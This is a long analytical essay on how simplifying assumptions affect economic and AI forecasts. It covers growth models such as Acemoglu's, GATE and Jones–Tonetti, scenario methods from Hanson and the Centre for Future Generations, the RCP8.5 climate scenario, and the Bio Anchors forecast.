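Forecasters also make false assumptions because they couldn't finish the calculation otherwise. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls these tractability assumptions and thinks they should replace Musgrave's heuristic kind. Mäki keeps the two separate, since an assumption that makes the mathematics easier may also be negligible, and then nobody has a reason to relax it. But he agrees that an assumption's convenience is no evidence about the world. An assumption may help economics students learn, or journals may reject papers without it, but it could still ruin a forecast.

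Hindriks's main example is Robert Solow's 1957 method for measuring productivity growth, which economists still use and will use to look for the effects of AI. Solow weighted the growth of labour and capital by their shares of costs, subtracted both from the growth of output, and counted the remainder as productivity growth. The weights depend on marginal cost, which nobody can observe directly. Solow therefore assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price, and used shares of income instead.

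This can make productivity appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose firms charge 1.5 times their marginal cost and labour receives 40 percent of income. Labour's true weight is then 60 percent. If hours of work rise by 10 percent in a boom and nothing else changes, output rises by 6 percent. An economist using Solow's method attributes only 4 percentage points of that rise to labour and records the other 2 as higher productivity.

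Measured productivity tends to rise in booms and fall in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and argued that firms' mark-ups explained at least part of the pattern. Werner Roeger later compared two versions of Solow's measure, one based on quantities and one on prices, which ought to agree but don't. Mark-ups accounted for more than 90 percent of the difference. Solow's assumption of perfect competition may be harmless for measuring growth over several decades, when booms and recessions roughly cancel out, but it is risky for judging whether AI raised productivity last year.

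### The same assumption at two scales

A false assumption can also be harmless for small changes and decisive for large ones. The clearest example in AI forecasts is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input to production can replace another.

Let K be capital, such as buildings and machines. Let L be AI-augmented labour, the total work done by people and AI systems, measured in hours of human work. Many economists would relate them to output, Y, with a formula like this:

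> Y = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the two 0.5s give capital and labour equal weight. At σ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, the square root of K × L. If K and L both start at 1, output starts at 1. The table gives output when capital stays at 1 and labour increases.

| AI-augmented labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
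|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.048 | 1.049 | 1.049 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 31.6 | 266 |

When labour grows by 10 percent, output grows by 4.8 percent if the elasticity σ is 0.5 and by 4.9 percent if it is 1 or 2. To tell 0.5 from 2, an economist would have to measure output to within 0.2 percent and know that nothing else had affected it, so all three versions could have excellent records. But when labour grows a thousandfold, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises 266-fold if it is 2. At 0.5, output can never more than double, however much labour AI supplies, because there are too few buildings and machines for that labour to work with.

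Under Simon's principle of continuity, a false assumption is safe if it is close enough to the truth, but how close it must be depends on the size of the change. An economist who assumes an elasticity of 1 when the truth is 0.9 or 1.1 will make no noticeable error for a 10 percent increase in labour. For a thousandfold increase, the economist will predict that output rises 32-fold, when the true rise is 17-fold at 0.9 or 54-fold at 1.1. If labour grows without limit, output can never exceed 512 times its starting level at 0.9, but it has no ceiling at 1.

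The elasticity matters this much only because capital stays fixed. If AI systems build factories and robots as fast as they multiply, so that K also rises to 1,000, output rises to 1,000 whatever the elasticity. If K rises only to 100, output rises to 182, 316 or 433, depending on the elasticity. The assumption about how fast capital can grow may therefore matter more than the assumption about the elasticity.

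The assumption of equal weights matters less. Labour's share of income in rich countries has usually been closer to 60 percent. With weights of 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital, a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies output by 2.5, 63 or 375, depending on the elasticity. These numbers differ from the ones in the table, but the elasticity still determines whether the gain is modest or enormous.

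### Checking a result against several models

Changing one assumption at a time to see which results survive is a simple form of robustness analysis. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, by the biologist Richard Levins (1966), is the classic defence of the method and recommends studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," meaning that if the models lead to similar results, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

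Levins used three models to study how species evolve in unpredictable environments. One had only two kinds of habitat. Another had a continuous range of habitats but fixed the total tolerance that a species could spread over the range. The third followed a single gene with two variants. All three implied that an unpredictable environment favours species that can live in a wide range of conditions.

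Levins also gave an example of a result that was not robust, that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average. This followed from the standard equation for population growth, and another biologist had derived it from a model with many predators and prey. But Levins found that the two models agreed because they shared an unintended flaw, which was that a high breeding rate also made a population crash faster when it grew too large. Adding some outside predators to the standard equation could reverse the result.

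Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2007) argue in *Economics as robustness analysis* that much theoretical work in economics consists of deriving familiar results from new assumptions. They think this is worth doing because if a result still holds when an assumption changes, critics can't object to it just because that assumption is false.

A more controversial claim is that agreement between models also makes their result more likely to be true. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris 2021) contrasts models with bathroom scales. If scales from several manufacturers all show that someone weighs 300 pounds, the best explanation is that they do, because a person's weight causes the readings. The real economy doesn't cause a model's output like this. If five models with different false assumptions all predict rapid growth, the truth of the prediction may not explain their agreement.

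Despite her argument, robustness analysis is still useful to forecasters because it can show which assumptions a result depends on, and so which ones to investigate. But we shouldn't count published models of AI and growth as independent evidence, since many of them use the formula above or a close variant and may share its errors.

### Models that change colour

In *Chameleons*, the finance economist Paul Pfleiderer (2020) studied what happens when people stop mentioning a model's assumptions. He calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a doubtful connection to the real world but people apply its conclusions there anyway.

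Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes Pfleiderer's account of how a theoretical result comes to be treated as a claim about the economy. An economist, Q, builds a model, perhaps just to see what follows from some assumptions. Other people then write that "Q shows that X", when Q has shown only that X follows from those assumptions. Soon some of them treat X as a plausible claim about the economy. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, or that everyone must take X seriously until data refute it. Pfleiderer doesn't object to models used only as theory, but he does object when people defend a model as pure theory and then go back to using it as a guide to the world.

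In *カメレオン* (2014), the Japanese blogger himaginary reproduces Pfleiderer's example of a model in which banks do best by funding themselves mostly with debt. Pfleiderer says the model leaves out nearly everything economists know to be important about banks. He wants models to pass a "real world filter", a check that their assumptions fit what we already know, before anyone relies on them.

Pfleiderer argues that everybody uses such a filter, though critics could call it subjective. No economist would spend time on a theory that the height of male film stars determines next year's inflation, even if nobody had tested it. The economist Paul Krugman, commenting on the paper, suggested that the right question about an assumption is "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?"

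Pfleiderer's filter works well for film stars because everyone agrees about them. People disagree much more about advanced AI, and someone who finds 20 percent annual growth absurd may reject any model that predicts it. That would misuse the filter, which is meant for a model's assumptions. A surprising conclusion is a good reason to look for a bad assumption, but critics need to find one before they can reject the model.

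### What decides the published growth models?

Published models of AI and growth give results as far apart as those in the table, but the elasticity explains only part of the difference.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) has one of the lowest estimates, predicting that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from given inputs, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy that AI would affect by the average saving. About 20 percent of work was exposed to AI, and he expected 23 percent of that to be profitable to automate, or 4.6 percent of the economy. He estimated from experiments with early chatbots that AI would lower the total cost of this work by about 14.4 percent, and 4.6 percent of 14.4 percent is 0.66 percent.

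This multiplication ignores how easily tasks can replace one another, which matters little for changes this small. An elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2 would change the answer by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The deciding assumption is that AI will affect little work and save little on it. If AI halved the cost of 40 percent of the economy, the same multiplication would give a gain of 20 percent, but a full calculation gives 28 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and 40 percent with an elasticity of 2. Acemoglu's method is a good approximation only if the effects are roughly as small as he concludes.

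Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reached a very different result with GATE, a model it published in 2025. In GATE, companies invest in computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. With the default settings, which anyone can change online, economic growth can exceed 20 percent a year well before AI does every task. The deciding assumption is that enough computing power will eventually automate every task.

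The default settings also imply that the best investment in AI in the first year would have been about $25 trillion, dozens of times what companies were actually spending. The gap suggests that real investors are less certain about the future than the ones in the model, or less able to build so quickly. Either would slow growth, but the gap doesn't refute the model's account of what AI could do.

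Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti are much more cautious in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They expect growth to speed up, but they estimate that this will make output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. The effect is small because of what they call weak links. If tasks can't easily replace one another, the slowest ones hold back everything else.

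Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do an unlimited amount of the work in some of them. If those tasks make up 2 percent of the economy, output rises by only about 2 percent. If they make up 90 percent, it rises tenfold, and if they make up 99 percent, a hundredfold. These figures assume that displaced workers do nothing else. If they can all move to the tasks that AI can't do, output in the 90 percent case rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. How easily workers can change jobs, for example from truck driving to nursing, may therefore matter as much as how capable AI is.

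GATE has weak links too, so weak links alone don't explain why Jones and Tonetti get slower growth. The larger difference is that the links disappear faster in GATE. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on its history, while GATE bases it on computing power, which has grown far faster. Using history is a domain assumption. It is reasonable if AI resembles earlier machines, but general-purpose AI might not.

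Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, so no weak links remain. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that could hold back growth, and people keep only work that growth doesn't depend on. Output then grows in step with computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo and Jones don't contradict each other, since leaving even 1 percent of essential tasks to humans puts a ceiling on output, and automating all of them removes it.

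### Capital in the 22nd Century

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assume full automation. They argue that Thomas Piketty, the economist who warned that wealth would become ever more concentrated, was probably wrong about the past but will be right about the future. Machines used to need workers, but if AI and robots can replace people, owners of capital will receive nearly all income, and those who own and save the most will hold a growing share of wealth. They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

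Workers can become richer even as labour's share of income falls. In the formula above, with an elasticity of 2, if capital, including robots, rises to 1,000 while human labour stays at 1, labour's share falls from 50 percent to 3 percent. But output rises 266-fold, so wages rise about 16-fold. If robots were perfect substitutes for people, wages could fall to the cost of running a robot. The argument about inequality is sound in either case, but the argument for redistribution is more urgent if workers can't live on their wages.

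Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised a different assumption, that humans will still be in charge and property rights will still hold once AI can do everything. Trammell and Patel could treat this as a domain assumption, since a tax on capital is pointless if AI has taken control. That is a fair reply for an essay about inequality, but it would be unfair to cite the essay as evidence that shareholders will be safe.

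Whether Trammell and Patel's essay becomes a chameleon depends on how people use it. They recommend the tax for a world in which machines have replaced labour. A politician who wanted the tax next year would need to argue either that this world is coming soon or that the tax is a good idea even without it. Acemoglu's estimate is just as easy to misuse. Saying "Acemoglu shows that AI will add less than 1 percent" leaves out that he was describing ten years of modest automation, with no large gains from AI doing science.

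### What can we check now?

Acemoglu's inputs are the easiest to check, because firms are already using AI. Researchers can measure how many tasks it does, how much it saves and how long employers take to adopt it. Anyone using his method today should replace his figures for savings, because they came from experiments with chatbots for writing and customer service, done before AI agents could work for hours on their own.

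The elasticity is harder to check, but economists can look at spending instead of waiting for output to grow a thousandfold. Suppose AI halves the price of some small category of work, such as translation. If the elasticity between that work and everything else is 0.5, total spending on it falls by about 29 percent. With an elasticity of 1 it stays the same, and with an elasticity of 2 it doubles. These differences are far easier to see than 0.2 percent of output. William Nordhaus applied similar tests to the whole economy, including whether capital's share of income was rising, and concluded in 2021 that an explosion in growth was not near. His data came from before the current generation of AI.

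Estimates can still depend on how researchers set up the calculation. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their analysis, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was about 2.6, which would let a company with a million AI researchers make rapid progress on its existing chips. In another version, which accounted for the growing size of the companies' largest experiments, it was about zero, so the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips. More data on how companies run experiments could help show which version is right.

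Even a good estimate may not last, because the number economists measured can change along with the technology, which is Lucas's problem again. A translator who corrects AI drafts works with AI now, but might compete with the next version. Forecasters can partly allow for this by repeating the measurement as AI improves and seeing whether the number rises or falls.

Nobody can yet check whether AI will be able to do the last 1 percent of essential tasks, or whether human owners will keep their property afterwards. Robotics research gives some evidence on the first question, and research on how AI systems behave when people try to control them gives some on the second, but both are far from settled. Forecasters can only report what happens under each answer, and readers need to know which answers a single growth rate for 2060 assumes.

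## How do scenario writers choose their assumptions?

Ten yes-or-no questions about AI allow 1,024 different futures, and a scenario writer has time to describe perhaps ten of them, so the writer has to choose which premises to use. The writer may pick a premise because it is likely, simplifies the analysis, helps the scenarios cover a wide range, would lead to a terrible outcome, or makes a better story. These reasons can favour different premises, and a reader who guesses the wrong reason will misread the scenario.

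### A century without a major war

Hanson defends choosing some premises for their simplicity. In *Rah Simple Scenarios*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits that people in the "hard" sciences tend to roll their eyes at scenario planning, and that insiders can usually make it support whatever they want to say. He still finds it useful, especially when one scenario serves as a baseline and the writer defines the others as departures from it. For the baseline, Hanson often prefers a scenario that is easy to analyse over the most likely one.

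His example is a century without a major war. Even if such a war is likely, a peaceful baseline lets a forecaster add one between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, and see what difference it makes. Suppose three wars are possible this century, each with an independent 60 percent chance. The chance of no war is only 6 percent, while the chance of all three is 22 percent, the most likely of the eight combinations. But a forecaster who started with all three wars would have to work out what each one does in a world that also has the other two, while one who started with peace could study one war at a time.

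A baseline scenario needs more than simplicity. Hanson notes that a future in which an asteroid destroys all life is extremely simple, but forecasters usually don't want it as a baseline. He would choose some features because the forecast is about them, some because they are far likelier than the alternatives, and some because they make the baseline and its variations easier to analyse. He says economists often start from competitive markets for this last reason, even if they don't think most markets are competitive. With that assumption, they can easily calculate what happens when supply or demand changes.

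This differs from Friedman's defence of false assumptions, which was that the resulting predictions come true. Hanson's forecaster may expect a war, so a war wouldn't count against the peaceful baseline. The baseline is a reference point, like sea level for measuring mountains, and it works if it gives the right differences. If the forecaster predicts output of 100 in peace and 80 after a war, the war should actually lower output by 20. That is harder to check than an ordinary prediction, because nobody can observe the same century with and without the war.

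A simple baseline can also give the wrong estimate of an event's effect when that effect depends on other events the baseline leaves out. Suppose a war over Taiwan would cut world output by 10 percent, and so would a war in South Asia, but both together would cut it by 30 percent because, in a single war, the other region would replace some of the lost supplies. Someone who studied the wars separately would expect a combined loss of about 20 percent.

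Hanson compares his method to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. He says the keys probably aren't there, but it is a good place to plan a search of the dark. That is a fair defence as long as somebody then searches the dark. A commenter on the post wrote that all sciences idealise, and that the bigger problem is that scenario planners also divide the future into a few alternatives, which may not include what actually happens.

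The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, checks whether policy plans would work under the simple assumption that governments and companies all follow their incentives. A reader objected that this makes no sense with a president like Donald Trump. A team member replied that they weren't claiming the world really works this way, but that it counts against a plan if a major actor would have to behave very differently from its incentives. The team member would still accept such a plan given a good argument that the actor would behave as required.

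### Would ems find the most efficient institutions?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses competition to make forecasts, not just as a reference point, so it matters whether ems (brain emulations) would really compete as he describes.

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander observed that Hanson often predicts which institutions people will adopt by asking which would be best, on the grounds that stronger competition will push people towards them. He called this "a dangerous assumption for futurology". His example was an article from 1900, which Hanson had praised as a success, in which the engineer John Watkins predicted life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. One failed prediction was that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient.

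Alexander also saw that the assumption benefited Hanson, who had promoted prediction markets for decades. By assuming that ems would adopt the best institutions, Hanson could present these markets as part of a future society. An assumption that makes the analysis easier may therefore also suit the author's preferences.

Farrell, in the Washington Monthly, doubted that competition quickly produces efficient results even now. He accepted that organisations in the same market grow somewhat alike, but he thought this was due at least as much to politics, and to people's preference for others like themselves, as to anyone finding the best way to work. He expected social evolution to produce new arrangements haltingly and in unexpected ways. Following the philosopher Ernest Gellner, he thought social scientists could identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but not predict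 a particular one.

Hanson has a good answer about firms. Owners could copy a productive team of ems whole, so the best firms could replace the others much faster than they do today. Even Caplan agreed, in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It. Ems also think so fast that in a year or two they would have thousands of years of experience in which to find improvements.

The letters C, X and Q survived because readers were used to them, not because nobody had time to find a better alphabet. A newspaper that dropped them in 1900 would have lost readers, even if the new spelling was more efficient. Ems could be stuck with bad laws or technical standards in the same way, since no firm would gain by changing alone. Hanson's assumption is therefore safer for predicting how ems organise a firm than how they govern a city.

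### Which people would employers copy?

Caplan objects to an earlier step in the argument. He thinks nearly everything depends on which people employers copy, and wrote on Econlib (2016) that if employers copied the most "robot-like" people and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90 percent of Hanson's details would be wrong. He put Hanson in at least the 99th percentile of social scientists for number of forecasts, but wished Hanson had spent far more time defending his basic assumptions against the alternatives.

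Caplan checked five random pages from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, then lowered his estimate to about 80 percent. His check illustrates how much one premise can change. Hanson predicts that the copies of one person will form a clan, whereas Caplan's docile ems belong to their human owners' teams. Hanson expects the human share of wealth to become small, but in Caplan's version humans keep all of it, because ems are property and own nothing. Hanson also suggests that ems, who never get physically ill, might plead temporary mental illness to escape social pressures, while Caplan thought docile ems wouldn't look for excuses.

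Some predictions still held under the new premise. Caplan agreed with Hanson that the economy would grow faster, and thought docile ems made this even more likely, but he expected a few extra percentage points of annual growth rather than a doubling every month. He also thought Hanson was basically right that humans could live like retirees if ems were docile. Other objections had nothing to do with docility. For example, he asked why virtual beings would crowd into enormous cities, and why computer viruses wouldn't trouble them as much as germs trouble us.

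No ems exist, so Caplan could only compare Hanson's forecasts with his own opinions. The comparison still helps show which forecasts depend on the premise that ems are independent-minded. Hanson could defend that premise as a simple baseline, since nearly everything social scientists know is about ordinary people, and nobody has studied a society of copied, obedient workers. That would be a good reason to analyse ordinary ems first, but it wouldn't show that ems are likely to be that way.

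### Building a set of scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed a set of AI scenarios for policymakers between August 2024 and April 2025. It tried to cover a wide range of futures instead of working from one baseline, and it published an unusually full account of how it chose the scenarios.

The team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, then cut the list to nine, aiming to keep factors that were as independent of one another as possible. They dropped a global economic crisis, for instance, because it would matter mainly by making it harder for AI companies to raise money, and job losses because these would depend largely on how well AI could work without supervision. They then defined each remaining factor as a yes-or-no question. For example, the answer for "automated AI R&D" is yes if AI agents can speed up the whole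 research process at least threefold.

Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, mostly by looking at two or three answers at a time. Ruling out just one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

The team ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research because they thought it unrealistic. They also left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are available but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and they wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable.

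Another filter may have removed more futures than the team intended. It excluded those in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, unless countries have signed a safety agreement. An American front-runner could not meet both conditions, but a Chinese one could. The centre's account also defines the narrow American lead as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another, so it is hard to tell what the team meant to exclude.

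*The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates, and each includes a list of its assumptions. The writers grouped the futures they had not ruled out into about ten storylines, then revised them with the help of outside experts, avoiding people who worked directly for the industry. They first assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but after the experts' comments they added an ending in which the rivalry lasts without a war.

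Readers could still draw the wrong conclusions. In one ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open-weight model, and hackers use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated attacks. A reader might conclude that such models usually lead to disaster, not knowing that the team deliberately left out the harmless version. The centre also chose not to say how likely each scenario was, so readers may treat all ten endings as equally likely.

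Without probabilities, nobody can score the set of scenarios for accuracy either. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI progress levels off by late 2026, partly because companies run out of good training data. Progress hasn't levelled off, but this doesn't count as an error, because the centre never said it probably would.

### When readers remember the story

Farrell thought Hanson's work ended up close to good science fiction, although science fiction writers often bend their predictions to make a story more compelling. Hanson tried to resist this. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he hopes his scenario will sound more like a history text or business casebook than a comic book or film.

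A scenario gives dates for its events, and *AI 2027* has one in its title. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader complained that the team had told everyone there were only a year or two left. One of the scenario's authors called this uncharitable and said the team had always given probabilities spread over several years. The author's own median date for AGI had been 2028, and Lifland's, as far as the author could remember, had been 2030 or 2032. The reader replied that many other people also believed the team was highly confident about 2027, and suggested putting the current forecast on the front page.

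### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists had a similar problem on a much larger scale with RCP8.5, an emissions scenario published in 2011. In it, global carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* explains that RCP8.5's creators placed it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available for a world without climate policy. They called it a "very high baseline emission scenario" and attached "no likelihood or preference" to it.

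The RCP8.5 emissions scenario wasn't absurd at the time. Global emissions had grown by 30 percent in a decade and clean energy was expensive, as Hausfather, Peters and Forster recall in *On the death of RCP8.5*. But in 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario to be possible.

Scientists and journalists nevertheless widely described RCP8.5 as "business as usual", according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021). Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Convenience may also have contributed, since the effects of strong warming stand out from natural variation and researchers therefore need fewer model runs to detect them. That is a good reason to study an extreme scenario, but it isn't evidence that the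 scenario is likely.

The mistake makes a large difference to policy analysis. Hausfather (2026) calculates in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* that RCP8.5 would warm the world by about 4.9°C by 2100. The average scenario without climate policy leads to about 3.5°C. A policy that limits warming to 2°C therefore seems to prevent 2.9 degrees of warming compared with RCP8.5, but only 1.5 degrees compared with the average.

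Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, urged researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. That year, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5. *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) reports their argument that RCP8.5 matched total emissions since 2005 and that current policies would keep emissions close to it until mid-century. They recommended it especially for the period up to about 2050, but they also considered its emissions in 2100 highly plausible. The match with past emissions was weak evidence about 2100, because the main scenarios had hardly diverged by 2020, and a scenario that is good enough for 2050 can still be badly wrong for 2100.

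*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scenarios for the next round of climate models. It concludes that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent emissions. The new "High" scenario, which replaces that successor, has about half the carbon dioxide emissions and leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100 instead of about 4.7°C.

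President Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" He was treating a worst case as a failed forecast, after others had treated it as a forecast. The old worst case is about 1.7 degrees warmer than the path that current policies imply. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 degrees, and the rest of the gap exists because the worst case was never likely. Severe warming is still possible, since the climate may respond to emissions more strongly than expected. The High scenario has about a 5 percent chance of more than 4.4°C of warming.

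The new set's writers still chose premises for several reasons. For the High scenario, they could have assumed a rich world that runs on fossil fuels or a poorer, divided one, since both produced similar emissions. Hausfather explains that they chose the divided world, where adapting would be harder, because it was more relevant to studying severe risks.

Van Vuuren and colleagues also assume in every scenario that climate change has no effect on society, which they know is false. Other researchers will use the scenarios to calculate those effects, so including them at the start would complicate that work. Van Vuuren's team acknowledges that this matters most in the high scenarios, where the damage would be greatest. They call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and give no probabilities. They also warn against reading the "Medium" scenario, which extends the policies of 2025, as the most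 likely future, though readers could easily do so because of its name.

### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued in *If and Then* (2007) that an "if" can turn into an expectation within a single sentence. He was criticising debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement, in which a writer mentions a merely possible technology and then a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if people could stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. Nordmann thought that some people shorten this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

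Nordmann had three objections to such arguments. They depend on believing the premise too easily, and they waste scarce ethical concern on remote possibilities when existing technologies need attention. He also doubted that we have any standpoint from which to judge people whose nature and values would differ greatly from ours. He wanted ethicists to stop asking what the future will bring and instead ask why anyone should accept a particular promise about it now.

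Nordmann's targets included Nick Bostrom, who had written that anyone picturing 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false, and should also consider the possibility that it will exist by then. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. Nordmann was right that being unable to rule something out doesn't give it a probability. But Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved attention, which looks reasonable now that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task is 2047.

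Nordmann also distrusted a workshop's suggestion, extrapolated from progress between 2002 and 2006, that brain implants might let paralysed people communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. That date was too early, but the prospect was less remote than he thought. In 2023 two research teams reported implants that let paralysed people produce 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation.

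He considered climate change a better model for thinking about the future because people had first confirmed that the warming trend was real. Yet many climate researchers later made the mistake he described. They had excellent evidence of warming, but they treated RCP8.5 as a forecast, when it describes what would happen if emissions were very high.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the concern about speculation was a distraction. She argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, and that ethicists should focus on whatever would do most to promote what is valuable. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a severe enough harm is worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. This is a good answer when someone can estimate the probability, but otherwise a writer can make almost any scenario seem urgent by imagining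 a large enough harm.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar proposes that ethicists look no further ahead than a "technological horizon", which covers the futures we can understand reasonably well from what we know about today's AI and institutions. Within this horizon, he wants ethicists to ask what dangers and opportunities would follow if AI gained a particular ability, without predicting how everything will turn out. For example, he expects AI agents to concentrate power further if large technology platforms control them, but he doesn't conclude that this is inevitable.

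Lazar thinks that looking beyond the horizon is generally a bad strategy, though he suspects that even transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, lies within it. He gives two reasons: today's companies will probably build it using methods similar to today's, and the world it enters will look broadly familiar. The second reason supports forecasts of its arrival better than forecasts of what comes later, because transformative AI would by definition soon make the world unfamiliar. Lazar recognises this difficulty and recommends working out how one change would lead to another instead of just imagining the final result. By his standard, AI agents are a suitable subject for ethicists today, but a civilisation of ems probably isn't.

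He also rejects Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is scarce. He says that whether attention to future risks reduces attention to present ones is an empirical question that argument alone can't settle. His claim that conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype" is less convincing. RCP8.5 was a conditional projection whose creators expressly declined to assign it a likelihood, and people still exaggerated it for years.

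### Good enough for what?

Friedman judged an assumption by whether it was a good enough approximation "for the purpose in hand". People choose that purpose according to what they value. Engineers designing a dam can reasonably plan for a very high emissions scenario, because making the dam too strong only wastes money, while making it too weak can kill people. An economist who treats the same scenario as the expected outcome will overestimate the benefits of a carbon tax.

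Values also determine how much error is acceptable. A sea-level forecast that could be 20 centimetres too low may be good enough for the owner of a seaside car park but not for the operator of a nuclear power station next door. This applies Rudner's argument about inductive risk to assumptions instead of conclusions.

Applying Friedman's test for assumptions requires a normative choice of purpose and acceptable error, so the test isn't entirely value-free. Once people have agreed on these, whether an assumption meets the standard is a positive question, which values don't settle.

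The Centre for Future Generations wanted to help governments prepare, so it described futures in which people misuse powerful open-weight models. Those scenarios may be good enough for testing an emergency plan, but not for deciding whether to ban such models, because a ban would also prevent the futures in which the models do more good than harm. The centre disclosed that it had left those futures out, so an official considering a ban knows to ask for them.

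## How have AI forecasts built on simplified assumptions turned out?

Friedman would have told critics of a forecast's assumptions to wait and see whether the forecast came true. A few AI forecasts are now old enough to check in part. Nobody can check their dates for AGI yet, but the forecasters also had to predict nearer-term developments, such as how fast computing power would grow or how long a task an AI agent could finish.

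### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, released a long draft report that people call Biological Anchors, or Bio Anchors. She wanted to know when companies would be able to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her method had four steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system. Nobody knew, so Cotra took several guesses from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the plausible ones. Some started from the computation in a human brain, and one from all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the whole of evolution.
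2. Estimate how fast the computation in the largest training runs would grow, given what companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper.
3. Estimate how fast better algorithms would cut the number of operations needed.
4. Find the year in which companies could afford enough.

"Effective compute" grows by the growth in the second step multiplied by the growth in the third. If companies use three times as much computation as last year and their algorithms need half as many operations for the same result, effective compute has grown sixfold. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s.

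Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, replied in 2021 that the comparison with the brain was irrelevant. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AGI to arrive as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because computers use power differently. Yudkowsky thought that counting a brain's operations was no more informative, because computers use computation differently too. He also expected researchers to discover new kinds of methods, which no estimate of steadily improving algorithms would capture.

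In 2025 John Crox compared the model's inputs with data that Epoch AI had collected since. Crox was checking a 2023 update of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, but the two versions used similar growth rates. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses the comparison to explain what went wrong. The yearly growth rates were roughly these:

| | Assumed | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in a training run | 2.8× | 3.6× |
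| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, comes from the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, the best image-recognition system of 2012, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. She then lowered the figure, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a kind of AI that nobody has trained yet. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

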